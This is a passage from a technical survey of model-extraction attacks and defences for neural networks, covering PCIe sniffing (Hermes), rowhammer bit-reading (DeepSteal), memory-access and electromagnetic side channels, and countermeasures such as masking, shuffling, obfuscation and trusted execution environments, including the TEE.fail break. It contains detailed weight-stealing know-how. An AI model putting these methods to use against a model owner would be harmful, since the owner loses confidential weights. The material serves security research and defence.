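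Regazzoni and colleagues had recovered both the architecture and the weights of a binarized network on an FPGA a year earlier. In the last of the survey's four physical attacks, Gongye and colleagues (2023) recovered 8-bit integer weights from a convolutional network on an FPGA. The accelerator's design was encrypted, so they had to work out how the hardware was organised as well as what network it ran. Their attack also requires carefully chosen inputs, while Batina and colleagues only needed to know the inputs.

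### Zeros that never reach the memory

Hua and colleagues (2018) attacked an accelerator that stored its data in external memory. Encrypting the data did not hide which addresses the chip used, or when. They used this traffic to list possible architectures for AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two image networks. The SqueezeNet candidates differed widely in accuracy after only three passes through the training data, compared with the usual 70 or so, so an attacker could quickly discard the poor ones.

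They found a way to the weights in accelerators that save memory traffic by not writing zeros. Take a neuron with a weight of 2 for input x and a bias of −1, and set all its other inputs to zero. It outputs

$$\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

As the attacker increases x from zero, the chip writes nothing to memory until x passes 0.5, where the output becomes positive. At that point the weight times 0.5 cancels the bias, so the weight is twice as large as the bias and has the opposite sign. Repeating this for each input gives the neuron's weights relative to its bias. Like the query attacks, this method finds critical points, but it finds them from the number of memory writes.

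Batina and colleagues point out that the attack requires the original training data and a chip that leaves out zeros. Hua and colleagues also used a malicious circuit they had added to the hardware to observe the traffic.

### Copying the weights on their way to the graphics card

A graphics card usually receives its instructions and data from the computer's main processor through a connection called PCIe. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded this traffic in *Hermes Attack*. They assume that a company sells or leases a machine containing a secret network, and that it has secured the main computer and the graphics card but not encrypted the data travelling between them. The customer can then record all of this data by connecting an analyser to the link.

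Nvidia does not publish the format of these commands, so Zhu and colleagues first had to work it out by running networks they already knew. This showed them which program on the graphics card belongs to which type of layer, and where each command contains settings such as the stride.

The attack itself requires a recording of one image being classified. In the tests, each recording held one to four million data packets, of which only 1–2% were useful. The attacker puts the packets in order, then identifies the program that each command starts, which gives the type of layer, and reads its settings. The commands also contain the memory addresses of each program's inputs and outputs. If one layer writes to an address that another reads from, the two are connected. This also reveals shortcuts, including where they start, which Kurian and colleagues could not always determine from emissions. Finally,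 the attacker traces the address of each layer's weights back to the packets that delivered them and copies the numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy of original and copy |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% |
| VGG-16 for small photographs | 15,001,418 | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% |

Zhu and colleagues obtained the same accuracy on three Nvidia cards, and processing each recording took 5 to 17 minutes. The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards. Equal accuracy is much better evidence of a true copy here than in an attack that estimates the weights, because this attacker copies the weights themselves.

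The Hermes paper calls its attack the first to steal a whole network, but the eight earlier attacks in its comparison do not include CSI NN, which had appeared the year before. Rakin and colleagues object that Hermes uses an overt channel rather than a side channel, since it reads unprotected data. That makes the attack easier to block, but no less damaging on a machine that doesn't encrypt the link it reads.

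Depth adds little difficulty to an attack that reads weights from the PCIe link, because weights from every layer cross the link as numbers in packets. The attacker doesn't need to know what a weight will be multiplied by, and a lost packet damages one block of weights without making the next layer's harder to read. An attacker who infers a weight from emissions, by contrast, needs all the earlier weights and enough variety in the layer's inputs.

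This attack has different limits. The version of VGG-16 for large images takes up about 500 megabytes, and the traffic it produced slightly exceeded the analyser's memory. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a larger analyser or combining several partial recordings. The attack also misses any layer that the main processor computes itself. The recording presumably has to include the transfer of the weights to the card, because a card that already holds them only needs new inputs.

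### Stealing some bits and training the rest

DeepSteal, an attack by Rakin and colleagues, also reads weights from memory, but only some of their bits. It assumes a known architecture, so an attacker facing an unknown network would first have to recover the architecture by another method. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the network.

The attack uses a weakness called rowhammer. Memory chips store bits in rows of cells, and activating one row very often can flip bits in a neighbouring row. A vulnerable cell flips most easily when the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value. Suppose the attacker stores a 0 in such a cell and a 1 in the cell above it, while the cell below holds a secret bit. If rowhammer flips the attacker's 0 to 1, the secret bit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. The attacker changes only their own data, so the network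 keeps working normally.

One round reveals only the bits that lie next to vulnerable cells, so the attacker has to repeat the process with the weights in different places. Rakin and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds over about 17 days on a ResNet-18 with 11 million 8-bit weights. They recovered the leading bit of about 90% of the weights and all eight bits of 55–63%, depending on the layer.

They filled in the rest by training. If the attacker knows that a weight starts with the bits 010, it must lie between 64 and 95. Training starts from the middle of that range and keeps the weight inside it. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed, and weights without useful bits can take any value. To pull the partly known weights towards the middle of their ranges, the training minimises

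$$\mathcal L+\lambda\sum_l\lVert W_l-W_l^{\text{mean}}\rVert$$

Here 𝓛 is the usual measure of error on labelled images, W<sub>l</sub> contains the weights of layer l, W<sub>l</sub><sup>mean</sup> contains the midpoints of their ranges, and λ sets how strongly the weights are pulled toward those midpoints. The attacker has about 8% of the original training data. For comparison, Rakin and colleagues also trained networks with the correct architecture on the same data without using any stolen bits.

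| Network and task | Original accuracy | Architecture only | With stolen bits | Fidelity with stolen bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 72.7% | 89.2% | 90.6% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 70.9% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| ResNeXt-50, 100 types of object | 69.7% | 32.8% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The stolen bits help most when the task is hard to learn from little data. For the traffic signs, the architecture and a few thousand images were nearly enough. The CIFAR-10 copy of ResNet-18 reached 88.7% accuracy with the leading bits alone, which took only about ten days to collect. Adversarial examples made on the copy with all the stolen bits reduced the original's accuracy to 1.9%, compared with 62.6% for examples made on the architecture-only copy.

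The VGG-11 result is less realistic because Rakin and colleagues reused the share of stolen bits they had measured on ResNet-18 and listed the same attack time for both networks. VGG-11 has twelve times as many weights, so collecting the same share could take far longer.

An attacker on a shared machine could in principle run Cache Telepathy and then DeepSteal, since both require only a program. Rakin and colleagues cite attacks like Cache Telepathy to justify assuming a known architecture, but they did not test the combination.

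### Newer chips and language models

Each physical attack on newer hardware has so far covered only one of the two steps, recovering the architecture or recovering the weights. Kurian and colleagues' attack on the Edge TPU recovered only the architecture, while BarraCUDA and Kraken started from a known one, including in Kraken's test on a language model. Edge devices, such as cameras and cars, run a network where it is used. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attack on such a device that had recovered the parameters of every layer in a trained network of realistic depth and complexity. Hermes recovered all the layers of such networks, but on desktop graphics cards. Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack recovers both the architecture and the weights from a network's answers alone, but only for networks about the size of LeNet-5.

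The table compares the main attacks in this section. The number formats for the physical attacks come from Horváth and colleagues' survey, except for the integers in Batina and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Architecture | Weights recovered | Access | Preparation | Number format | Largest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Recovered | All, by their account, with no step for biases | Probe near the chip | Timing profiles, optional | 32-bit floating point, 8-bit integers | About 279,000 weights |
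| Ito and colleagues, 2021 | Recovered | 100% | Electromagnetic measurement | Identical device | 1 bit | Binarized network on an FPGA |
| Hua and colleagues | Short list of candidates | Relative to the bias | Memory addresses and timing | Training data to compare candidates | Only zero or non-zero matters | AlexNet, for the architecture |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recovered | 100% | Analyser on the PCIe link | Known networks on the same type of card | Copied as transmitted | 15 million parameters |
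| Rakin and colleagues | Given | 55–63% complete, leading bit of about 90% | Program on the same machine | Map of vulnerable memory cells | 8-bit integers | 11 million weights |

### What a wrong architecture does to the weights

Horváth and colleagues argue that an attacker who mistakes a non-square kernel for a square one could end up with a copy that doesn't work. They did not test this, but a small calculation shows how the error would develop.

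In this example, a 2×2 kernel with the weights 2 and 1 in each row is applied to the 4×4 image, whose pixels are numbered row by row from 0 to 15. In the top left corner, the kernel covers pixels 0, 1, 4 and 5. The attacker mistakes it for a 1×4 kernel, which would cover pixels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both kernels take four multiplications at each position. For simplicity, we assume that the pixels vary independently and by the same amount, and that the signal is proportional to the running sum.

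The attacker finds the first two weights correctly, because both kernels start with pixels 0 and 1. Next the chip adds 2 times pixel 4, but the attacker's prediction adds a candidate weight ŵ times pixel 2. The correlation between the predicted and the measured sums is

$$r(\hat w)=\frac{2^2+1^2}{\sqrt{(2^2+1^2+2^2)\,(2^2+1^2+\hat w^2)}}=\frac{5}{3\sqrt{5+\hat w^2}}$$

The correlation is highest at ŵ = 0, so the attacker records a weight of zero. The correlation there is about 0.75, but the correct weight would have a correlation of 1 if the kernel shape were right. The fourth weight also comes out as zero, with a correlation of 0.71, giving a kernel with the weights 2, 1, 0 and 0.

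If all the pixels are 1, the real kernel gives 6 and the copy gives 3. On other images, the copy ignores half of the pixels that matter. The attacker then uses these outputs as the inputs to the second layer, so all the predictions for that layer are wrong, and the error passes to every later layer. Rounding and ReLU often remove tiny errors, but they are unlikely to correct an error that affects almost every position in every image.

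Simulations by Horváth and colleagues suggest that some networks tolerate very little error in their weights. When they added random noise to the weights of trained networks, MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only when the correlation between the noisy and original weights exceeded 0.9994. For the example kernel and its false copy, that correlation is only 0.30. Deeper ResNets were more sensitive to noise than shallower ones, but depth does not fully explain sensitivity, since DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, was less sensitive than MobileNet, with 27. Qaiss and colleagues object that random noise does not realistically model how errors develop during an attack, where each mistake influences the next guess.

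Hermes has a similar problem with very large blocks of weights. The command doesn't give the amount of data, so Zhu and colleagues calculate it from the layer's settings. A convolution with 3×3 kernels, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. An attacker who thought the kernels were 5×5 would look for 204,800 weights, 131,072 more than exist. The error would spoil that layer, but the attacker could still read the others.

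### Checking the architecture against the weights

An attacker can also use weight recovery to find mistakes in the recovered architecture. Batina and colleagues did this when they used correlation to find the boundaries between layers. The same approach should work for kernel shape, though nobody appears to have tested it in these attacks. The attacker could try each plausible shape on a few weights and keep the one with the highest correlation. In the example, the third weight is enough to choose between the two shapes, because the best correlation is 1 for the right shape and 0.75 for the wrong one.

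Real measurements would make the choice less clear. The correlation does not fall to zero, because most of the predicted sum still comes from the two correct weights. Noise reduces both correlations, so the attacker needs enough traces to see the difference between them. Natural images shrink that difference further, because nearby pixels tend to be similar. Pixel 2 then partly predicts pixel 4, so the false third weight comes out as a plausible number instead of zero. Random inputs would be better for this test, although Qaiss and colleagues found that natural images work better for recovering the weights of deep layers.

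An attacker can notice some mistakes without computing any correlation. If the attacker missed the pooling layer in the twelve-parameter network, they would expect neuron A to receive four values, but its trace would contain only two multiplications. A missed ReLU is harder to notice. For the strip 3, 2, 2, 4, 2, the convolution gives 1, 0, −2 and 2, and pooling these values directly gives (1, 2), the same result as with ReLU. The results differ only when both values in a pooling window are negative, so predictions made without the ReLU would still fit many of the runs.

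Attackers who calculate weights from critical points could check the residual instead, but only if they collect extra points. A neuron with n inputs has n weights and a bias, but its scale is arbitrary, which leaves n unknowns. Some weights and bias will therefore always fit n critical points, even if the attacker has used the wrong pixels. For a 3×3 kernel with one input channel, the tenth point would be the first to reveal a mistake.

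An attacker who can see the network's outputs can compare them with the finished copy's. This tests the recovered architecture and weights together, but a mismatch doesn't show which layer is wrong. Checking each layer before starting on the next avoids wasting traces and computing time on weights that depend on an earlier mistake.

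## Which protections inside the device stop the reconstruction?

All the physical attacks that Horváth and colleagues surveyed assume a device with no countermeasures. Chip designers have long protected cipher keys against the same kinds of measurement, and researchers have adapted many of those protections to neural networks. Each one interrupts one step of the reconstruction, so its value depends on whether the attacker can recover the weights another way.

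### Disguising the layers

A trace shows the layers that the device runs, and the owner can change those layers without changing the network's output. In the twelve-parameter network, the owner could duplicate neuron A and give each copy an outgoing weight of 1.5 instead of 3. On the pooled values (1, 2), each copy outputs 1, so together they contribute 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, as before, but the layer now has three neurons. The owner could also insert a layer that passes on A's and B's values unchanged.

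*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) automates such changes for GPUs. It can also split a convolution into smaller ones, surround a kernel with zeros, add a layer whose weights are all zero, and control which operations the GPU fuses into a single step. It searches for the combination that causes the most errors in an attacker's classifier within a given time budget. On ResNet-18, the classifier's predicted layer sequence differed from the true one by 44 insertions, deletions and substitutions, and the network ran only 2% slower. In another test, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93. *DNN-Alias* (2023) uses a related method to make all of a network's layers produce similar traces, so that the classifier can't distinguish them.

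An attacker who has NeurObfuscator can learn to undo its changes. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) ran NeurObfuscator on 2,000 random networks and trained a translation model to turn the disguised sequences of layers back into the originals. This reduced the errors in the recovered sequences by 52% on average, though they assumed that the attacker already had the correct layer sizes. They also proposed ReDLock, a defense that chooses the changes at random, which made NeuroUnlock's error rate 2.16 times as high.

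Some attackers can train the disguised architecture and get an accurate network without undoing the disguise. *ObfuNAS* (2022) therefore describes a search for disguises that make the trained network inaccurate.

### Why a disguise often makes little difference

If the device runs a published architecture, the attacker has a short list of candidates and can test each one on a few weights. Researchers who protect weights often treat the architecture as public. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019), for example, assumes that only the parameters are secret.

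Extra layers also do little to stop an attacker who then recovers the weights. If the trace correctly shows every layer that runs, the attacker can recover the weights of neuron A's twin, or the ones and zeros of a layer that changes nothing, like any other weights. The copy is then larger than the original but gives the same answers. The added depth does make correlation power analysis (CPA) harder, and a disguise that makes the attacker misjudge a layer's size is a bigger obstacle. Neither affects an attacker who works from the network's answers, because those stay the same.

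### Hiding the memory accesses

Encrypted memory still reveals the addresses that Hua and colleagues' attack relied on. Designers have tried padding the layers, adding dummy data, shuffling the accesses, and fusing or splitting layers. According to *NeuroPlug* (2024), these methods leave the attacker with more candidate architectures but don't hide the number of accesses or the moment when the chip first reads a finished output, which marks the start of the next layer. Fake memory traffic helps even less. In a test cited by Ahmadi and colleagues, random noise of 5% to 30% raised the DeepSniffer attack's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16, whereas a safe defence would need to raise it to about 1.

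Oblivious computation is a more thorough solution. *TENNOR* (2026) defines it as computation whose memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. Oblivious RAM achieves this by adding reads and writes and periodically moving the data, so an observer learns how many operations take place but not which data they use. *SparseLock* (2023) reports that each real access requires at least log N accesses, where N is the number of addresses, or about 20 for a million addresses if the logarithm is to base 2. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reports up to ten times the memory traffic, which makes the method impractical for GPUs.

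DNNCloak, a design with less overhead, scrambles the addresses with a lightweight cipher. Because each address always maps to the same scrambled address, an observer can presumably see when the chip returns to the same place. For attacks through a shared cache, Mohammadi and colleagues list partitioning, which gives each program its own part of the cache but reduces speed. These protections only cover memory. The chip still does the same calculations, so an attacker with a probe can measure its power use or emissions.

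### Splitting a number into random shares

Masking removes the correlation that CPA depends on. For each run, the chip splits a secret number s into two shares with a fresh random number r. In this example, all numbers have two bits:

$$s_1=r,\qquad s_2=(s-r)\bmod 4$$

"Mod 4" means that results wrap around, so −1 becomes 3 and −2 becomes 2. The table shows the second share for two secrets, with the binary form in brackets.

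| First share (r) | Second share if s = 1 | Ones in both shares | Second share if s = 3 | Ones in both shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (00) | 1 (01) | 1 | 3 (11) | 2 |
| 1 (01) | 0 (00) | 1 | 2 (10) | 2 |
| 2 (10) | 3 (11) | 3 | 1 (01) | 2 |
| 3 (11) | 2 (10) | 3 | 0 (00) | 2 |

The first share is a random number. For either secret, the second share takes each of the four values equally often. On average, one of its two bits is 1, so the power it draws has no correlation with the secret.

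Weighted sums are easy to mask, because the chip can compute them separately for each share and add the results. Neuron A has weights (2, −1) and bias 1, and its inputs are 1 and 2. Suppose the chip picks the random numbers 3 and 5, and splits the 1 into 3 and −2, and the 2 into 5 and −3. The first shares give 2·3 − 5 = 1, and the second give 2·(−2) + 3 = −1. Adding these two sums and the bias gives 1, the correct result. An attacker who knows the inputs can't predict either sum without knowing the random numbers.

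Dubey and colleagues built the first masked neural network chip, on an FPGA. It ran a binarized digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. An attack succeeded with 200 traces when the random number generator was off, but failed with 100,000 when it was on. Masking increased the time per image from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles and required 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the FPGA's basic units of logic.

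### Combining the shares

The two shares together still contain the secret. In the table, the total number of ones averages 2 for both secrets, but it is always 2 when s is 3, and either 1 or 3 when s is 1. An attacker who measures both shares can subtract the average from the total and square the result, which gives 0 when s is 3 and 1 when s is 1. CPA then works on the squared values.

Dubey and colleagues tried such a second-order attack on their own chip's activation function, and it succeeded with about 3,700 traces, whereas the ordinary attack had failed with 100,000. But their measurements had little noise. Noise hampers second-order attacks more than ordinary ones because the attacker squares the noise along with the signal. Splitting each number into three shares would force the attacker to combine three measurements. However, multiplying two masked numbers requires combining every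 share of one with every share of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of shares.

*BoMaNet* (2020) describes the first design to mask every operation in a network, which the researchers tested with 2 million traces. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) reports that this design takes only 3.5% longer but needs 5.9 times the circuit area, whereas *Make Shuffling Great Again* reports that it takes 3.5 times as long. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) adds shuffling to a fully masked design to protect against second-order attacks.

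A later design adapted the network to modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* reports that the design used 42.6% fewer lookup tables than earlier protected designs and passed a first-order test with up to a million traces. But *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites an attack that broke this kind of implementation through changes in power use caused by heat.

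### Signs, ReLU and floating-point numbers

These masked chips ran binarized networks, and masking is harder for the arithmetic that most networks use. Many ciphers use numbers that wrap around, as in the example above. Neural networks normally use ordinary subtraction, so a share can be negative, and its sign reveals something about the secret. For an 8-bit pixel value a and a random 8-bit number r, Dubey and colleagues calculated that a − r is positive about 75% of the time if a is in the upper half of its range, and 25% if a is in the lower half. They protected the sign with pairs of wires that carry opposite values, which keeps the power use nearly constant. A statistical test could still detect the sign after 40,000 traces.

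The chip can't apply ReLU to each share separately. If the shares are 5 and −7, the number is −2 and its ReLU is 0, but applying ReLU to each share gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. The chip must find the sign of the sum without computing the sum. Dubey and colleagues' circuit did this one bit at a time, with fresh randomness for each of 19 bits. Ciphers have nonlinear steps too, but the one in AES handles only one byte at a time.

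Floating-point arithmetic also rounds numbers, which can destroy the secret. If the secret is 0.1 and the random mask is 1,000, the second share should be −999.9, but the nearest number the 16-bit format can store is −1,000. Adding the shares then gives 0 instead of 0.1. A smaller mask would preserve the number but would no longer hide its size. This kind of masking is therefore a poor fit for the 16-bit networks that Horvath and colleagues attacked. An owner could convert the network to integers first, but it might lose some accuracy.

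### Random order

Shuffling changes the order in which the chip processes the numbers without changing the numbers themselves. CPA depends on knowing when each weight appears in a trace, and shuffling changes that moment in every run.

The standard shuffling program repeatedly swaps an element with another at a random position. To choose the position, it divides a random number by the number of elements still to be placed and takes the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the division leaks these numbers into the power trace, so an attacker can undo every swap and put the pieces of the trace back in order.

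*Make Shuffling Great Again* presents a fix. Suppose the chip stores the secret numbers 3 and 2, whose product, 6, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The chip multiplies 7 by 3, adds a random multiple of 5, such as 10, and divides the result, 31, by 5. An attacker who reads this division learns 31, 5 and the remainder 1, none of which is the position. The chip then multiplies the remainder by 2, using only additions and subtractions, to get the correct position, 2.

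The researchers tested shuffling on a microcontroller running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. A few hundred traces recovered a weight from the unprotected version, while 50,000 traces recovered only a weight's sign from the protected version. The protection added 4% to 10% to the running time. Shuffling weakens the signal but doesn't remove it, so an attacker with enough traces can still succeed, and BarraCUDA used up to 20 million traces.

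This version shuffles only the multiplications within each neuron and keeps the neurons in order. An attacker should therefore still be able to read whether each ReLU is active, as Coqueret and colleagues did, and calculate the weights from critical points. Earlier researchers also shuffled the neurons, which would make it harder to match each reading to its neuron. *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites their estimate that CPA would need about 47 million measurements even for a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons.

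### Random omissions and random delays

MACPruning, a defence that Ding and colleagues published in 2025, randomly skips some of the less important pixels in the first layer. This shifts the traces in time and hides from the attacker which products the running sum contains. In theory, the number of traces the attacker needs grows exponentially.

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) got around this protection in *Double Strike*. The program first checks whether a pixel is important and then whether to skip it, and each outcome leaves a segment of a different length and shape in the trace. They sorted the segments by shape, kept those for important pixels and ran CPA on them. On a microcontroller, they recovered 96% of the important weights among each neuron's first eight. The original code was not available, so they attacked their own version. They also describe how an attacker could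 defeat a version without these branches, since the important pixels would still be the only ones that the program never skips.

Breier and colleagues used random delays to hide the type of activation function. On their microcontroller, ReLU took 0.02 milliseconds on average, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52. With the delays, the averages rose to 6.31, 6.72 and 6.81 milliseconds, and single runs ranged from about 3 to 10, so one measurement no longer identified the function. The delays added 2.8% to 11% to the computing time of a neuron with 4,096 inputs, such as those in VGG-19's last layer.

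But the averages still differ by about as much as before. If the delays are spread evenly over the observed range, averaging 2,000 runs reduces the random variation to about 0.05 milliseconds, while ReLU and sigmoid are 0.41 milliseconds apart. So an attacker could still tell ReLU from the other two functions by taking more measurements. Breier and colleagues' statistical test did not check this, because it compared fixed inputs with random ones for the same function. The delays also don't hide the weights. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) makes each function's duration independent of its input, but this doesn't prevent a ReLU's state from showing in the chip's emission.

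### Encrypting memory and the link to the graphics card

The Hermes attack copied weights from an unencrypted link, so encrypting the link stops it. Recent servers do this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hides code and data from the rest of the machine and its owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one such set-up, which combines Intel's TDX technology with Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode. The processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the cloud operator's software never has. The set-up also encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. This protects the weights wherever they are in the system, so DeepSteal, which infers bits in memory, should recover only encrypted bits.

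The network's owner also needs to know that the machine has these protections. The hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The owner can check the signature before sending the weights.

A TEE doesn't prevent every side channel. Zhang and colleagues used Intel's energy counters to read the states of ReLUs inside an SGX enclave, an earlier kind of TEE.

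### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on memory encryption. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots to record all the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs less than 1,000 US dollars.

The encryption is weak because it is deterministic. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same result. If a memory location holds only a few possible values, the attacker can therefore build a dictionary that links each encrypted version to its value. This would hardly work on the weights directly, because AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights, and these have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary.

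The researchers extracted cryptographic keys instead, including one that Intel's TDX uses for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and a model owner who trusts the false attestation would send the weights to that machine. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which rely on the processor's TEE.

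Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks with an interposer out of scope. Intel (2025) said that its earlier position had not changed after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation.

The weakness was a known compromise between encryption strength and memory capacity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that Intel's original SGX used stronger memory encryption, but server designs switched to deterministic encryption to protect terabytes of memory. *TEE Anchor* notes that a real fix requires new hardware in the processor.

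How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. A customer of a cloud service can't easily install an interposer in a guarded data centre, so the network's owner mainly has to trust the cloud operator. A company that sells machines containing its secret network has no such protection, because the buyer can open the case.

Guards don't stop an attack that works through software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers exploited a flaw in the firmware decryption of the chip's built-in security processor to run their own code on it. They then used faulty access controls to read the root secret from which the chip derives the key that signs attestation reports.

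### Shielding part of a network

Cameras and other small devices often have a trusted execution environment (TEE) that is too slow and has too little memory to run a whole network. Some designs therefore keep only a small secret in the TEE and run most of the calculations on the GPU, using disguised weights because the attacker can read the GPU. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) reviews these schemes and proposes a new one, ConvShatter.

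NNSplitter, one of the lightest schemes, replaces only 0.002% of the weights with random values. GroupCover found that an attacker can identify the replaced weights, because a trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size and the replaced ones form visible clusters in it. The attacker can then retrain only those weights.

Other schemes disguise every weight but fail if the network started from a public model, because a company's further training usually changes most weights only slightly. Suppose a public kernel has the weights (2, −1, 3, 1) and the company's version has (2.1, −0.9, 3, 1.2). The scheme multiplies the private weights by a secret factor of −4, which gives (−8.4, 3.6, −12, −4.8), and mixes the kernels up. The attacker compares each disguised kernel v with each public kernel u using their cosine similarity:

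$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. Here it is −0.998, close to the extreme of −1, so the two kernels clearly belong together. The attacker then estimates the secret factor as

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}=\frac{-61.2}{15}=-4.08$$

Dividing the disguised weights by this number gives about (2.06, −0.88, 2.94, 1.18), which is very close to the company's secret weights. According to Zheng and colleagues, this kind of attack works against Soter, a scheme that multiplies weights by hidden factors.

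ConvShatter is meant to break this resemblance by splitting each kernel into parts. For the kernel (2, 1), the scheme might use the random kernel (5, −3) and the secret coefficient 0.4. The GPU receives the random kernel and the remainder, (2, 1) − 0.4 × (5, −3) = (0, 2.2). For the input (1, 2), the GPU computes −1 with the random kernel and 4.4 with the remainder. The TEE then uses the secret coefficient to compute 4.4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 4, the same result as the original kernel. The scheme also adds decoy kernels and changes the order of kernels and channels.

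Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker the architecture, the public model and up to 10% of the training data. They divided the accuracy of the attacker's copy by that of a copy trained only on the network's answers, so a value of 1 means the disguised weights did not help the attacker.

| Scheme | Protection of the weights on the GPU | Relative accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.60 |
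| Magnitude | Replaces the largest weights | 2.44 |
| Soter | Multiplies weights by secret factors | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | Scales weights and adds noise | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | Mixes weights with one another | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | Splits kernels and adds decoys | 0.56 |

ConvShatter's 0.56 overstates its advantage over GroupCover. An attacker whose copy came out worse than one trained on answers alone could ignore the disguised weights and train on the answers, so the practical minimum is 1, and GroupCover already comes close to that. ConvShatter is faster, averaging 71% of the unprotected speed, compared with 56% for GroupCover. But these figures come from GroupCover's competitors, in a draft whose abstract still contains a placeholder for the main time saving.

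The draft also leaves open how the TEE hides the inputs it sends to the GPU. It adds random noise to each input and later subtracts the noise's effect, which it has calculated in advance. One algorithm in the draft uses a single noise pattern prepared beforehand, while another generates new noise for every input. A reused pattern m would be unsafe, because subtracting two disguised inputs removes it:

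$$(x_1+m)-(x_2+m)=x_1-x_2$$

Using new noise for every input avoids this, but the TEE must either prepare and store a matching correction for each input, or calculate it on the spot and lose much of the speed advantage. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines a similar problem in language models.

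## Do restrictions on outputs and queries stop it?

Protections inside the device leave the network's answers unchanged, so they don't affect a customer who computes the weights from those answers. To stop that customer, the owner can make the answers less informative, train the network differently, or limit and monitor the queries. Carlini and colleagues expected that noise, label-only answers or detection would each defeat their 2020 attack. Other researchers have since built attacks that adapt to some of these defences.

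### A slope lost to rounding

Suppose the small network with neurons A and B runs on a server that rounds every output to two decimal places. With x = 0, the exact output is 3 − 3y until A switches off at y = 1, so the true slope is −3. The attacker queries y = 0.5 and y = 0.501. The exact outputs are 1.5 and 1.497, but the server returns 1.50 for both, so the estimated slope is 0. If the second point is y = 0.502, the server returns 1.49 and the estimate is −5. With errors this large, the attacker can't tell whether a neuron has switched.

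Rounding as a defense predates the attacks on deep networks. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that rounding class probabilities to two or three decimals weakened some attacks on simpler models, but those attacks still did far better than ones using only labels. Rounding had no effect on attacks against regression trees, which sort inputs into groups and return one number per group.

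Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course report from MIT, tested rounding on small ReLU networks. They rounded outputs to N bits, which means to the nearest multiple of

$$s=2^{1-N}$$

The original attack produced a useful copy in eight of nine runs when outputs had 64 bits, and in none when they had 32 or fewer. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average, so the protection seemed to have no downside. Rounding the weights instead protected the network much less. The original attack still worked with 16-bit weights, because a network with slightly different weights still has exact slopes.

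### Wider steps

The attacker can recover the slope by moving the two points further apart. At y = 0.101 and y = 0.9, the server returns 2.70 and 0.30, which gives a slope of −3.004. The rounding error in each output is no larger than before, and dividing by a longer distance reduces its effect on the slope. Both points must lie in a region where no neuron switches. The attacker checks this by querying the midpoint, where the output should be halfway between the other two outputs.

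Noman and colleagues used this principle to build a new attack. It measures the slopes in every input direction at many points along a line and gets the signatures from how the slopes change between neighbouring points. The table shows the results of three trials on each of two small networks and one trial on a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons.

| Bits | Rounding step | Useful copies of the small networks | Error of the larger copy | Queries for the larger copy |
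|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0000000005 | 6 of 6 | 12% | 7.7 million |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 6 of 6 | 11% | 9.0 million |
| 18 | 0.000008 | 5 of 6 | 35% | 12.2 million |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 1 of 6 | 68% | 31.5 million |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0 of 6 | 74% | 47.8 million |

A copy counted as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is a loose standard. The attacker needs wider steps when rounding is coarser, and at 16 bits the regions between critical points were usually too narrow for those steps.

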